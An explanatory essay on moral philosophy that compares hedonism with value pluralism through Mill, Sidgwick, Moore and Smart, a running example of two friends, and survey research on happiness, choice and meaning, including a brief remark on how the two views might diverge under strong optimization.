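# Hedonism and value pluralism: agreement in ordinary life and divergence under strong optimization

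## What do hedonists and pluralists disagree about?

In moral philosophy, hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake and pain the only thing bad for its own sake. Pluralism is the view that several things are good for their own sake, usually including pleasure but also things like friendship, knowledge and freedom. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, traces hedonism back to the Indian philosopher Cārvāka, around 600 BCE, and to Aristippus in Greece. Its best-known modern defenders are the English utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), most philosophers who have written on the question have sided with Plato and Aristotle, who thought that something besides pleasure is good in itself.

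The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* uses "pleasure" broadly, to include contentment, relief, gratitude and tranquility as well as ecstasy, and "pain" to include boredom, grief and shame. Philosophers disagree about what makes all these states one kind of thing. Some hold that pleasure is a single feeling, like a taste, that many different activities cause. Others, including Sidgwick, find no such common feeling when they introspect, and conclude that an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it. Anyone hoping to manufacture pleasure would have to produce that single feeling on the first view, and both an experience and a mind that likes it on the second.

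Pluralists disagree among themselves about which goods belong on the list. The philosopher William Frankena drew up one of the longest lists, which includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism from relativism. Pluralism is a claim about what value is like, and it does not imply that all value systems are equally true.

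### One friendship, two justifications

Both definitions use the phrase "for its own sake". A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to. Medicine is the standard example of instrumental value, because nobody would want it if it did not bring health or relief. One way to find out what someone thinks has intrinsic value is to keep asking what is good about each thing they mention, until they can only answer that it is just good.

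Suppose two friends, Ruth and Tom, have had supper together every Thursday for twenty years. A firm in a distant city offers Ruth a job at a much higher salary. She asks a hedonist and a pluralist for advice, and both tell her to turn it down and keep having supper with Tom.

The hedonist says the friendship is valuable because Ruth enjoys Tom's company, the suppers lift her mood for days, and she would be lonely in the new city. The hedonist takes enjoyment to be good in itself, with no further reason to give. The pluralist accepts all this and adds that the friendship is also worth having in its own right. So the two advisers agree that the friendship is valuable, and they may agree exactly on how much pleasure it brings, but they disagree about whether it has any value beyond that pleasure.

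Heathwood proposes to settle such disputes by imagining a person who has the supposed good but gets no enjoyment from it. Suppose Ruth turns up every Thursday and Tom is loyal and kind, but she feels no interest or enjoyment. Heathwood thinks it rather implausible to insist that she is better off for having him, and counts this as some evidence for hedonism. The idea is that nothing can benefit a person unless it engages her in some way.

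The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a friendship that one friend doesn't enjoy is probably not much of a friendship. A pluralist who holds a "hybrid" theory will also agree with the hedonist that the joyless suppers do Ruth no good. On such theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes, a good such as friendship benefits a person beyond the pleasure it brings, but only if she enjoys or wants it.

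We can separate the pleasure from the friendship by supposing that Tom has despised Ruth from the start, but acts the part so well that she never finds out. Her Thursdays feel exactly as they would have felt with a real friend. Heathwood discusses a similar case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a businessman dies content, sure that his family loves him and his firm is thriving, when in fact his wife has been unfaithful, his children despise him and his partner has embezzled the money. A hedonist has to say that his life went about as well for him as a life can go, since he enjoyed it so much. Kagan finds this hard to believe, but other people think that what the man never knew never hurt him. A pluralist who values friendship can easily explain what is missing when affection is faked. A hedonist has to deny that anything is missing, or say that the defect is something other than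 a loss of well-being.

### What people want and what is good

Hedonism about value is easy to confuse with psychological hedonism, the claim that people want their own pleasure and want everything else only as a means to it. Bentham contributed to the confusion by asserting both views in the opening lines of his most famous book, where he says that pain and pleasure determine what people ought to do and what they will do.

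The psychological claim is weak. Suppose Tom falls seriously ill and Ruth wants him to recover. A psychological hedonist has to hold that she wants this only as a means to her own relief. She will be relieved if he recovers, but, as Heathwood points out, it does not follow that she wanted his recovery for the sake of the relief. Joseph Butler observed in 1729 that people want esteem, love and knowledge, none of which is the same thing as pleasure. A defender can always suggest a hidden selfish motive, even for a soldier who chooses a painful death to save his comrades, but being able to suggest one is no reason to believe it exists.

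None of this counts against hedonism about value. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, was a hedonist who granted that a man may prefer freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude, even if he doesn't expect freedom to be more pleasant. He claimed that when people reflect calmly on why freedom or knowledge matters, they can justify its importance only by its contribution to happiness. He saw no necessary connection between what people seek and his conclusion about what they ought to seek.

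The older argument from psychological hedonism also backfires, on Heathwood's analysis. Getting from "people desire only pleasure" to "only pleasure is good for people" requires the premise that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for her. That premise is a rival theory of well-being, which places the good in getting what one wants, so anyone who relies on it has given up hedonism as the basic theory. Pluralists should also be careful about inferring value from desire. A hedonist can accept that Ruth wants Tom's friendship for its own sake and still hold that the friendship is good for her only because of the pleasure it brings.

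### Good for a person, good for the world

Something can be good for a person, meaning that it makes their life go better, and it can also make the world better. Philosophers call the first kind of good welfare or well-being. The two usually go together, but not always. If Tom turns out to be a swindler who has ruined dozens of pensioners, his pleasant Thursdays are still good for him, but many people would deny that they improve the world.

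A person can therefore be a hedonist about welfare and a pluralist about the world, and arguments about one do not carry over to the other. The idea that a benefit must engage the person who receives it supports hedonism about welfare, at least if pleasure is a matter of liking. It does not support hedonism about the world because, as Heathwood remarks, nothing could engage a universe. Some of the most persuasive cases for pluralism concern only the world. For example, the philosopher W. D. Ross compared two universes with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the second, the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first universe better, though a hedonist about the world has to rank the two as equal.

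G. E. Moore, who attacked hedonism in the early twentieth century, recommended judging things by imagining them in isolation. Hedonism implies that a world containing only pleasure would be better than a world with slightly less pleasure that also had knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. Moore thought this absurd. He also doubted that "good for me" means anything beyond "good", a challenge that Thomas Hurka revived in 2021 and Eden Lin answered in 2025. Most writers on well-being still distinguish what is good for someone from what is simply good. Some of them add that well-being is the only thing that ultimately matters, a view called welfarism. A welfarist who is a hedonist about well-being can hardly be a pluralist about what makes a world good.

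The relevant question depends on who is choosing. Ruth, who is considering a job offer, is mostly asking what would be good for her and for Tom. An agent deciding how to use a whole planet's resources has to ask which outcome would be better, and that includes asking whether people like Ruth and Tom should exist at all.

### A standard and a method

Hedonism is a standard for judging how good things are, not a method for making everyday decisions, so a hedonist may have excellent reasons not to think about pleasure very often. Sidgwick held that the end by which people judge conduct need not be the end they consciously aim at. If people produce more general happiness by acting from other motives, they should act from those motives. People also cannot gain some pleasures by pursuing them directly, such as the warmth of caring for a friend, which requires caring about the friend.

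Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a hedonist who notices that treating friends as a means to happiness is spoiling the happiness. He therefore learns, deliberately at first, to attend to them for their own sake, and both his friendships and his mood improve. He is not deceiving himself, but he would reconsider if the friendships got worse or his happiness declined.

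So a hedonist can spend twenty years of Thursdays thinking and feeling just as a pluralist does. Ruth would learn very little about which theory each of her two advisers holds from watching how they treat their friends. She would learn more by asking what would persuade them to give a friend up.

### Pleasure without the friend

In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let the animals switch on the current themselves. *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973) recounts that some of the rats neglected their food and pressed the lever every few seconds for hours. If the current gave them pleasure, as their behaviour suggested, this was direct production of pleasure, which means causing pleasure by acting on the mind or its physical basis, without the activities that normally give rise to it. A rat with a lever does not need to eat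 or mate to get the reward, and a person with a similar device might not need supper with Tom.

In strong optimization, a very capable agent with a large stock of resources searches a vast range of ways to arrange them for the one that scores highest on some measure. The measure could be anything, such as pleasure, knowledge or the number of paperclips. Ruth, by contrast, is choosing between two options that both leave nearly everything in her world as it was. Strong optimization is also separate from producing pleasure directly, which someone can do without optimizing anything, by switching on an electrode for an hour after work. The problem for friendship arises when an agent can do both. If it scores the world by how much pleasure it contains and can make pleasure directly, it has no obvious reason to produce it through Ruth and Tom's friendship. It might prefer to build hedonium, hypothetical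 matter that yields as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources.

In Ruth's actual circumstances, a Thursday supper is well worth a few hours and the price of a meal. It gives her a kind of happiness that she could not easily get any other way and that seldom leaves her worse off the next day. The hedonist told her to stay for that reason, taking for granted the current means of producing pleasure and the time and money they require.

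Does the agreement between hedonists and pluralists depend on how hard it currently is to produce pleasure? If so, it rests on human brains and current technology, and could end when they change. Otherwise, there must be a firmer connection between pleasure and the other goods, one that would prevent even an agent with unlimited means from maximizing one of these goods while discarding the rest. J. J. C. Smart raised this question in 1961 in *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics*.

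The other question is whether it would be evidence for either theory if the two stopped agreeing. Suppose circumstances did change, and the hedonist now advised Ruth to replace her Thursdays with something easier to get and far more pleasant, while the pluralist told her to keep them. Many people would recoil from the hedonist's advice and conclude that hedonism is false. A hedonist could reply that people who have always got their happiness from friends would recoil in the same way even if hedonism were true.

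## How do Mill and Sidgwick explain friendship, knowledge, virtue and freedom as sources of happiness?

John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick both accepted that people want friendship, knowledge, virtue and freedom for their own sake, and thought hedonism could explain why. Mill described how people come to love things they first wanted only as a means to pleasure. Sidgwick argued that people approve of these goods roughly in proportion to the happiness the goods produce. On either account, a hedonist has good reasons to tell Ruth to keep her friend, and those reasons are facts about how human beings get pleasure.

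### How a means becomes part of happiness

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill (1863) holds that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He thinks this is enough to establish happiness as one of the things worth having. To establish it as the only one, he needs to show that people never desire anything else, and he admits that they seem to desire other things, such as virtue. Fewer people desire virtue than happiness, but their desire is just as sincere.

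Mill compares virtue with money to explain how people come to want it for its own sake. A pile of coins has no more natural appeal than a pile of shiny pebbles, and people want it at first for what it will buy. But they come to associate it so strongly with the things they enjoy that they love it directly. A miser may go on wanting more money while he loses interest in everything he could spend it on. Mill thinks people come to love virtue in the same way. A child who tells the truth to avoid a scolding may grow into a woman who takes pleasure in her honesty and feels wretched after telling a lie. By then she wants virtue as a part of her happiness rather than as a means to it.

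Mill considers this tendency very fortunate, because the pleasures people acquire in this way last longer than the primitive ones, fill more of a life and can even be more intense. He thinks a utilitarian should want the love of virtue to be as strong as possible, since it makes a person a blessing to others. The love of money, power or fame often leads people to harm others, so a utilitarian should tolerate it only until it does more harm than good.

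This sounds like a concession to pluralism. If virtue is one part of the end and music is another, then more than one thing seems to be good for its own sake. Mill even writes that each ingredient of happiness is desirable in itself, and not just as a contribution to a total. But the miser's coins are physical objects, so they can't be part of his happiness in the way that a pleasant feeling can. Mill could use "happiness" to cover anything a person loves, in which case his theory would be pluralism under another name. Or he could mean that the miser's happiness includes his enjoyment of owning the coins.

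Mill's other remarks support the hedonist reading. Earlier in the book, he defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. He also says that people who want virtue for its own sake feel pleasure at being aware they have it, pain at being aware they lack it, or both. A person who felt neither would want virtue only for its other benefits. Someone of firm character will often do the right thing out of habit, with no thought of enjoying it, but Mill calls this settled will "a means to good, not intrinsically a good". It is useful because people need to rely on one another, and feelings come and go. Similarly, he honours a martyr who gives up his own happiness for other people's, but considers a sacrifice wasted if it makes nobody happier.

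So the parts of happiness are pleasures, and Mill sorts them by what people take pleasure in. This keeps him a hedonist, but it creates a problem. If what matters is Ruth's enjoyment of being a loyal friend to Tom, she would lose nothing by being wrong about her loyalty, provided that she never noticed.

### Affection, curiosity and liberty

Mill thinks that when people with comfortable lives are dissatisfied, the usual cause is that they care only about themselves. Selfish interests lose their value as death approaches, but people who will leave behind someone they love, or who care about the future of humanity, can be as interested in life then as they were in their youth. Affection also exposes people to new kinds of suffering, and Mill lists the unkindness or early death of loved ones among life's great evils, along with poverty and disease.

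Mill thinks the main cause of an unsatisfying life, after selfishness, is a lack of education. He says people with cultivated minds find endless interest in nature, art, poetry and history. People can tire of these subjects, in his view, but only if they never really cared about them and just wanted to satisfy their curiosity. Mill also ranks mental pleasures above bodily ones in quality, which raises a separate question about whether he is still a hedonist.

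In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good. He says he will not rely on any abstract right to freedom and that his final appeal is to utility, so he has to show that freedom makes human lives go better.

Part of Mill's case for freedom is that people differ in what pleases and pains them. A coat fits only if it is made to measure or chosen from a large stock, and a life is harder to fit than a coat. Mill thinks people are the best judges of how to live their own lives, because even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. When the public interferes in someone's private life, it will therefore probably do so in the wrong way and in the wrong place. For example, if Ruth's neighbours decided that everybody should spend Thursday evenings singing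 in a choir, this might suit most of the street but not Ruth. The argument would be weaker if somebody else came to know Ruth's feelings better than she did.

Mill adds that people develop judgement only by making choices, just as they develop muscles only by using them. Society benefits too, because a few original people try out new ways of living that others can copy.

Some passages of *On Liberty* are harder to reconcile with hedonism. Mill complains that hardly anyone sees "any intrinsic worth" in individual spontaneity. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thinks replacing real people with them would be a considerable loss. A hedonist can explain that loss if the machines feel nothing. But Mill also imagines a man whom others guide along a good path, so he never has to use his own judgement, and asks what his "comparative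 worth as a human being" would be, which is hard to read as a question about pleasure.

But Mill denies liberty to children and, notoriously, to entire peoples he calls barbarians, because he thinks freedom does them no good until they can learn from free discussion. Here he treats freedom as a means, although a pluralist could also hold that freedom has intrinsic value and that other values sometimes outweigh it.

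### Sidgwick's two appeals

Mill's account depends on the claim that wanting a thing and finding it pleasant are "two parts of the same phenomenon". Sidgwick thought this debatable, and noted that Joseph Butler had believed the opposite to be a necessary truth. He was also unconvinced by arguments from how desires begin, because even if a baby wants only pleasure, it does not follow that adults do. He therefore needed an argument for hedonism that did not rely on psychological hedonism.

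Sidgwick first asks what people want when they want things like truth and freedom. A man may prefer a painful truth to a comforting fiction, even if he expects no benefit from knowing it. If he later discovers that what he believed was false, he will think he made a mistake, although his experience at the time was the same. If he had only been choosing between two experiences, this discovery could not have made his choice a bad one. So he must also have wanted his beliefs to match the facts. Sidgwick calls such links between a mind and something outside it "objective relations", and he finds the same pattern in people's love of freedom, virtue and beauty. Friendship also fits this pattern. If Ruth found out that Tom had despised her all along, she would think she had wasted her Thursdays with him, even though she had enjoyed them.

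Sidgwick agrees with pluralists that people want to know the truth, not just to feel that they know it. He denies only that knowing the truth is good apart from its effect on how anyone feels.

To support this, Sidgwick first asks readers to judge for themselves, in what Butler called "a cool hour", whether the objective relation is worth having apart from all the consciousness that accompanies it or results from it. With knowledge, that leaves a mind whose beliefs match the facts but make nobody happier, now or later, and Sidgwick sees nothing worth having in that.

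Sidgwick then turns to ordinary opinion. He admits that it cannot settle the matter, because some thoughtful people judge knowledge and art to be ends in themselves. But he claims that people generally praise these goods, "roughly speaking, in proportion" to the happiness they produce, and he examines each in turn.

Sidgwick says that this is obviously true of beauty. He had observed in an earlier chapter that nobody would think it rational to create beauty in nature if no one could ever contemplate it. He also asks whether people would still want any degree of freedom if they were certain that it did not tend to promote happiness, and he thinks it would be paradoxical to say yes.

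Sidgwick observes that people admire a discovery most when somebody has shown that it is useful. He gives three reasons why they also respect research with no obvious use. Knowledge that seemed useless has often proved useful later, inquiry is an innocent pleasure, and the habits of mind that produce useless results also tend to produce useful ones. When a line of research seems to lack even indirect uses, people start to complain about wasted effort. He concludes that public honour for science follows "a tolerably exact utilitarian scale". He adds that when people seriously question whether a kind of research is legitimate, as they had recently done with experiments on live animals, both sides usually argue about its effects on happiness.

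Virtue is an awkward case because so much moral talk encourages people to have more of it that asking whether anyone could have too much sounds odd. Sidgwick points to moral fanatics, whose devotion to virtue leads them to neglect other conditions of happiness. He thinks that once people accept that this can happen, they will also accept that the general happiness should be the standard for how far to cultivate virtue.

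This evidence is uneven. The thought experiment about freedom removes all happiness, so it shows at most that freedom is worthless without happiness, not whether a free and happy person is better off than an equally happy servant. The animal experiments caused a great deal of pain, which pluralists also object to. Sidgwick's explanation of the respect for useless research is plausible but very flexible, since almost any inquiry might turn out to be useful one day.

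Mathematicians may enjoy a proof because they already think it is worth understanding. If people generally take pleasure in what they think is good, approval and pleasure will rise and fall together even if pluralism is true.

### Why common sense still resists

Sidgwick concedes that common sense dislikes the idea that happiness is the only ultimate good. He gives four explanations, which he thinks together account for the dislike without giving anyone a reason to reject hedonism.

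The word "pleasure" makes people think of its coarser kinds, but Sidgwick uses it for any feeling that a person wants to keep or to have again. People also know from experience that some pleasures do more harm than good. Bentham called these "impure", and Sidgwick thinks that people are reluctant to count them as good even hypothetically.

People also tend to hear hedonism as advice to pursue their own happiness, which offends both their sympathy and their reason. It is a disappointing aim too, since one person's happiness is small, brief and easily lost. Sidgwick means the happiness of every sentient being, present and future, which he thinks is vast enough to satisfy the imagination.

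Sidgwick's other two explanations rest on the difference between judging actions by happiness and always aiming at it. A hedonist has good reasons not to aim at happiness all the time, whether their own or everybody's. People work better when they concentrate on a limited goal, and the happiest lives seem to include interests in things other than anyone's happiness. It is therefore rational, though only "indirectly and secondarily", to pursue truth and beauty for their own sake. When such pursuits compete, Sidgwick still uses happiness to judge how far each should go.

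### The paradox of hedonism

People often get less pleasure by aiming at it, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism. Ruth, for example, is delighted by good news from Tom's doctor only because she already wanted him to be well.

Sidgwick called this the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism", but he didn't think it made the pursuit of pleasure futile. He described that pursuit as "practically self-limiting", meaning that a sensible hedonist will sometimes put pleasure out of mind. He thought this wasn't very difficult, since people in every occupation tend to lose sight of the goal they started with. Mill's example of this tendency is the miser, who comes to want money for its own sake.

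Mill made a similar point in his autobiography, in a passage that the encyclopedia article *Paradox of hedonism* quotes. He had come to think that people are happy only if they focus on something other than their own happiness. In *Utilitarianism*, he wrote that people who know they can do without happiness have the best chance of getting it, because they worry less about what might go wrong.

The paradox gives hedonists a strong reason to want people to love their friends for their own sake, as Railton's hedonist learned to do. It gives them less reason to care whether that love does the friends any good. Ruth's delight depends on her wanting Tom to be well and believing that he is, so a false report that he was well would please her just as much, at least until she found out. The paradox also holds only if nobody can produce the delight without first producing the desire, which neither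 Mill nor Sidgwick could test.

### The demand for a common measure

Finally, Sidgwick asks how pluralists would choose between the things on their list. Suppose a laboratory can learn something new only by causing animals pain and spending money that would otherwise go to an art gallery. A hedonist can at least say that we should compare the effects on happiness. A pluralist needs a standard for weighing knowledge against beauty, and both against happiness unless they think happiness has no value. Sidgwick reports that he has not found such a standard and cannot construct one, and he gives this as a reason for accepting hedonism.

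G. E. Moore refused the demand for system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he thought philosophers should not seek it at the expense of truth. If several things are good, a theory has to include them all, even if the result is untidy.

The lack of an exchange rate between knowledge and pleasure makes decisions difficult, but it doesn't seem to be evidence that knowledge is worthless. The difficulty is more serious for a strong optimizer, which has to score every possible outcome, than for a person, who can weigh a friendship against a salary without a formula.

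### Moore's replies

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argues that Sidgwick's case depends on an appeal to what we judge on calm reflection, and that Sidgwick made this appeal unfairly. Sidgwick asked what knowledge or beauty is worth without pleasure, but never asked what pleasure is worth without anything else. Moore thinks we have to consider each element in isolation, and that even then their separate values may not add up to the value of the whole.

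Moore calls a whole an organic unity when its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, gives the example of two states worth 5 units each on their own and 15 together. Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, so a part is worth the same wherever it occurs. On his view, the two states are still worth 5 each when joined, and the whole contributes another 5. He could not accept the alternative explanation that joining them raises the value of one state from 5 to 10.

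The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes Moore's view as a sum, which makes it easy to see where he thinks Sidgwick went wrong. Let *a* be the value of pleasure on its own, *b* the value of contemplating something beautiful without any pleasure, and *c* the extra value of the two combined. Then:

value of enjoying beauty = *a* + *b* + *c*

Sidgwick judges, on calm reflection, that knowledge and friendship have no value without pleasure, and infers that all the value comes from the pleasure. This follows only if combining pleasure with knowledge or friendship adds no further value, and he gives no argument for that. Pleasure might be worth very little by itself, and contemplation nothing, while the enjoyment of something beautiful is worth a great deal. Moore believes this is the case. A pluralist who agrees with Moore can accept that joyless knowledge and joyless friendship are worthless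 and still reject hedonism.

To find out how large *a* is, Moore imagines that nothing exists except consciousness of pleasure, in the greatest quantities. The minds that feel it are not aware that they are conscious. He thinks no one could consider this very desirable.

Sidgwick died in 1900, so we have to construct his answers from what he had already written. He thought a pleasant experience is simply one that the person having it likes. If so, no pleasure remains once Moore has taken away every experience that someone might like. Sidgwick also held that only the person having a feeling can judge directly how desirable it is, and only at the time. If so, an outsider who finds Moore's scene unappealing is in no position to judge the pleasure in it. These replies are fairly strong against the argument about pleasure in complete isolation, but much weaker against the point about *c*, because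 Sidgwick still needs a reason to think that what people enjoy adds nothing to the value of their enjoying it.

Moore also objects that the proportion between approval and happiness is irrelevant, even if it exists. Sidgwick compares people's approval of a thing with all the happiness that eventually results from it. But hedonism is a claim about ends, so he argues that Sidgwick should compare states apart from their consequences. Moore thinks common sense plainly disagrees with Sidgwick about these comparisons, because people consider many states better than others that are far more pleasant. Sidgwick could reply that people are confusing ends with means, and that they prefer the less pleasant state because it usually leads to more pleasure later. Moore grants that Sidgwick could say this, but then he would be correcting common sense instead of relying on it.

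To keep ends and means apart, Moore uses an early example of an extreme case against hedonism. He describes a heaven without contemplation of beauty or personal affection, where the inhabitants get the greatest possible pleasure from perpetual "bestiality", by which he seems to mean crude sexual indulgence. If suppers like Ruth and Tom's were the best way for humanity to reach this heaven one day, Moore says, common sense would not accept this as a sufficient reason for having them. Yet if the greatest possible pleasure were available in this way, Sidgwick would have to call the result "a heaven indeed".

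Sidgwick could begin by objecting to Moore's word "bestiality", which brings to mind the coarse pleasures that Sidgwick thinks give pleasure a bad name. In real life, a person who pursued only those pleasures would probably end up bored, ill or lonely. Moore's heaven has none of these harms, but readers may be unable to suppress a distaste that usually serves them well. We could test this by describing the heaven more neutrally, as a place where everybody always feels as good as possible, though many people would probably still miss the friends and the beauty.

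Sidgwick could also doubt that people would enjoy this heaven as much as Moore supposes. If some of the best pleasures come from loving other people, a heaven without affection cannot contain the greatest possible pleasure, at least for creatures like Ruth. But Moore asks what would follow if people could get the most pleasure this way, so pointing out that they can't does not answer him.

Sidgwick's remaining option is to accept the conclusion. By "pleasure" he means feeling that is desirable to the person who has it, and this heaven contains as much of that as possible. He could agree that it would be a heaven and add that only the people living there are qualified to judge. He would then also have to accept Moore's inference that people should devote all their efforts to bringing it about.

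## How closely do the two theories agree in ordinary life?

J. J. C. Smart, who saw himself as updating Sidgwick, thought that hedonists and pluralists would hardly ever disagree about ordinary choices. In his half of the book he wrote with Williams, he starts from Bentham's remark that pushpin, a simple children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

### Poetry and pushpin

Bentham called a pleasure fecund if it tends to lead to further pleasures. Smart argues that poetry is far more fecund than pushpin. People get bored with pushpin, but someone who enjoys poetry will probably enjoy it for life. Poetry also develops the imagination and sensitivity that help people make others happy. Reading poetry may be no more enjoyable than drinking whisky, but it doesn't cause a headache the next morning. So even a strictly hedonist schoolmaster would rather his pupils enjoyed poetry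 and mathematics than marbles and sweets.

Fecundity can even justify a life with little pleasure. Smart imagines two brothers, one easy-going and contented, the other ambitious and often dissatisfied. The ambitious brother discovers a medicine or a better way of farming that allows countless easy-going people to live contentedly. A hedonist can prefer his life because of how it benefits other people.

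Smart thinks the same holds for cruelty. Moore believed that enjoying another person's pain is bad in itself, which Smart doubts. But sadists nearly always do harm, so a hedonist has good reason to oppose them. Smart concludes that people who want to do good will argue much more about what causes what than about what is good for its own sake. His main exception is a future in which people can stimulate their brains with electrodes.

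Smart offers no measurements, and his argument is better at ranking activities than at settling how much of each to have. The progress of mathematics may depend on a few thousand people, but a hedonist schoolmaster with thirty bored children who will never discover anything has to ask whether another hour of geometry is worth the boredom. He and a pluralist colleague would agree that the school should teach geometry, but he might stop well before the colleague, who thinks understanding a proof is valuable in itself.

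### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

If people nearly always chose the happier option, hedonists would rarely disagree with their choices. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. One choice was between an $80,000 job that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a $140,000 job with unusual hours that allowed only six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier, and the two answers matched 83 percent of the time.

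Another choice, similar to Ruth's, was between being near friends and earning more. Of the 422 Denver patients who considered it, 64 percent expected to be happier near their friends, but only 52 percent would choose that option. Fourteen percent would take the money despite expecting to be happier near their friends, and 2 percent would choose their friends despite expecting to be happier with the money.

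To explain such mismatches, Benjamin and colleagues had the students rate each option on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of choice, accounting for 38 percent of the variation. The other eleven aspects together accounted for 21 percent, and all twelve for 41 percent. A one-point rise in expected happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale. The corresponding figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status.

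These goods also overlap with happiness. When the researchers left the students' own happiness out of the calculation, the figures for purpose, control and family happiness roughly doubled, to 0.21, 0.17 and 0.15. So about half of the apparent influence of control over one's life, the good on the list closest to freedom, came from its association with expected happiness. A pluralist would expect some influence to remain after accounting for happiness, but a hedonist can explain part of it, because the happiness of one's family is still happiness and an option that gives a person purpose may also make other people happier.

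Many of the mismatches do not support pluralism. In all seven choices that involved money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness, but hardly any pluralist thinks money is good for its own sake. Some respondents may have wanted to provide for their families, and others may have wanted money for its own sake, like Mill's miser. Only 7 percent of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake.

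Students' choices matched their expectations of happiness least often when the stakes were highest. When they chose between an apple and an orange, 5 percent of their answers conflicted. But 35 percent would choose a practical career over one that followed their interests, even though they thought the second would make them happier. When the choice was between a highly selective college and a more sociable one, 56 percent expected to be happier at the selective college, but 75 percent would choose it. These figures exclude students who expected no difference in happiness, who made up 37 percent for the fruit and 6 percent for each of the other two choices. People seem to want education for more than the enjoyment they expect from it, though the reason could as easily be status or a better salary as knowledge.

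Participants imagined what they would choose and predicted which option would make them happier, and people can be wrong about both. Asking the same person both questions may also have exaggerated the difference between the answers. In comparable scenarios, the difference averaged 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when different people answered each. The 83 percent also does not directly measure agreement between the two theories, because people sometimes choose a happier option that a pluralist would advise against.

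### Feeling good and being satisfied

"Happiness" in surveys can mean how pleasant people's feelings are or how satisfied they are with their lives. A hedonist cares about the feelings. Someone could be satisfied with a life with few pleasant hours, and a hedonist would count that satisfaction only to the extent that it felt pleasant.

People's choices seem to follow life satisfaction more closely than pleasant feeling. Among the Denver patients, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11 percent of the time, and with how happy people expected to feel in a typical week 17 percent of the time. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the same economists, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, surveyed 561 American medical students about their choice of hospital training posts. Life satisfaction again matched the trade-offs in the students' choices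 more closely than pleasant feeling did, even when the economists added up the feeling over time.

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, in *Would you choose to be happy?*, got a different result when they asked people in Britain and the United States to trade levels of happiness against income, health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred every kind of happiness to everything except health, and preferred feeling good to being satisfied with life. Perhaps people give good feelings more weight when a survey names them than when comparing two actual jobs.

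The difference also matters for whole countries. Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, summarises an article on happiness research in which Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotion, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are. A government looking for a country to copy should therefore start with Latin America if it is hedonist, but with Scandinavia if it goes by life ratings.

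### Where happiness and meaning part

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, surveyed 397 adults online three times over a month. They asked people how happy they were and how meaningful they found their lives, without defining either term. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another, so people who rated themselves as happy usually found their lives meaningful.

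The researchers then looked for things that were associated with happiness or meaning but not both. The table gives partial correlations, which remove whatever the two have in common.

| | Happiness, apart from meaning | Meaning, apart from happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time feeling good | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Feeling connected to others | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Time with friends | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Share of time with loved ones | 0.02 | 0.17 |
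| Helping people in need | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Looking after children (parents only) | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |

Feeling connected to other people correlates with both happiness and meaning, as Smart would have predicted. The figures for helping people in need are less of a problem for his view than they seem. Helping had a small positive correlation with happiness (0.11) before Baumeister and colleagues controlled for meaning. They think that helping makes life meaningful, which in turn makes people happier. A hedonist counts that happiness whatever its source, along with the happiness of the people helped.

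Even in ordinary life, the two theories can disagree about stressful work. Suppose Ruth spends ten years compiling a dictionary of a language that only six elderly people still speak. She is often tired and worried, but she finds the work deeply meaningful. The hedonist adds up her pride and interest, the pleasure of the six speakers and their families, and that of a few hundred future readers, then subtracts her tiredness and worry. If the total is lower than she could achieve by doing something else, the hedonist tells her to stop. A pluralist may tell her to carry on, because a record of the language is worth having. Both advisers would have to guess at the totals, however.

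Ruth's sense of meaning does not show that the pluralist is right. The researchers suggest that missionaries, political activists and terrorists might have meaningful lives without being happy, and few people would say a terrorist's project is good because he finds it meaningful. The researchers also calculated so many correlations that some probably arose by chance, and they call their results tentative. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that the findings may apply only to North America.

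### Kind lies and bad news

Tom's brother died without forgiving him for an old quarrel. Ruth was at the bedside and heard the brother speak of Tom bitterly. Tom now asks her whether his brother mentioned him. A lie would comfort Tom, but he might learn the truth from a letter or a nurse, and then he would doubt other things Ruth tells him, including that she enjoys his company. People who lie whenever it seems kind also misjudge fairly often whether it is. So a hedonist has good reason to recommend a firm habit of honesty, and will probably agree with the pluralist that Ruth should look for something to say that is both gentle and true.

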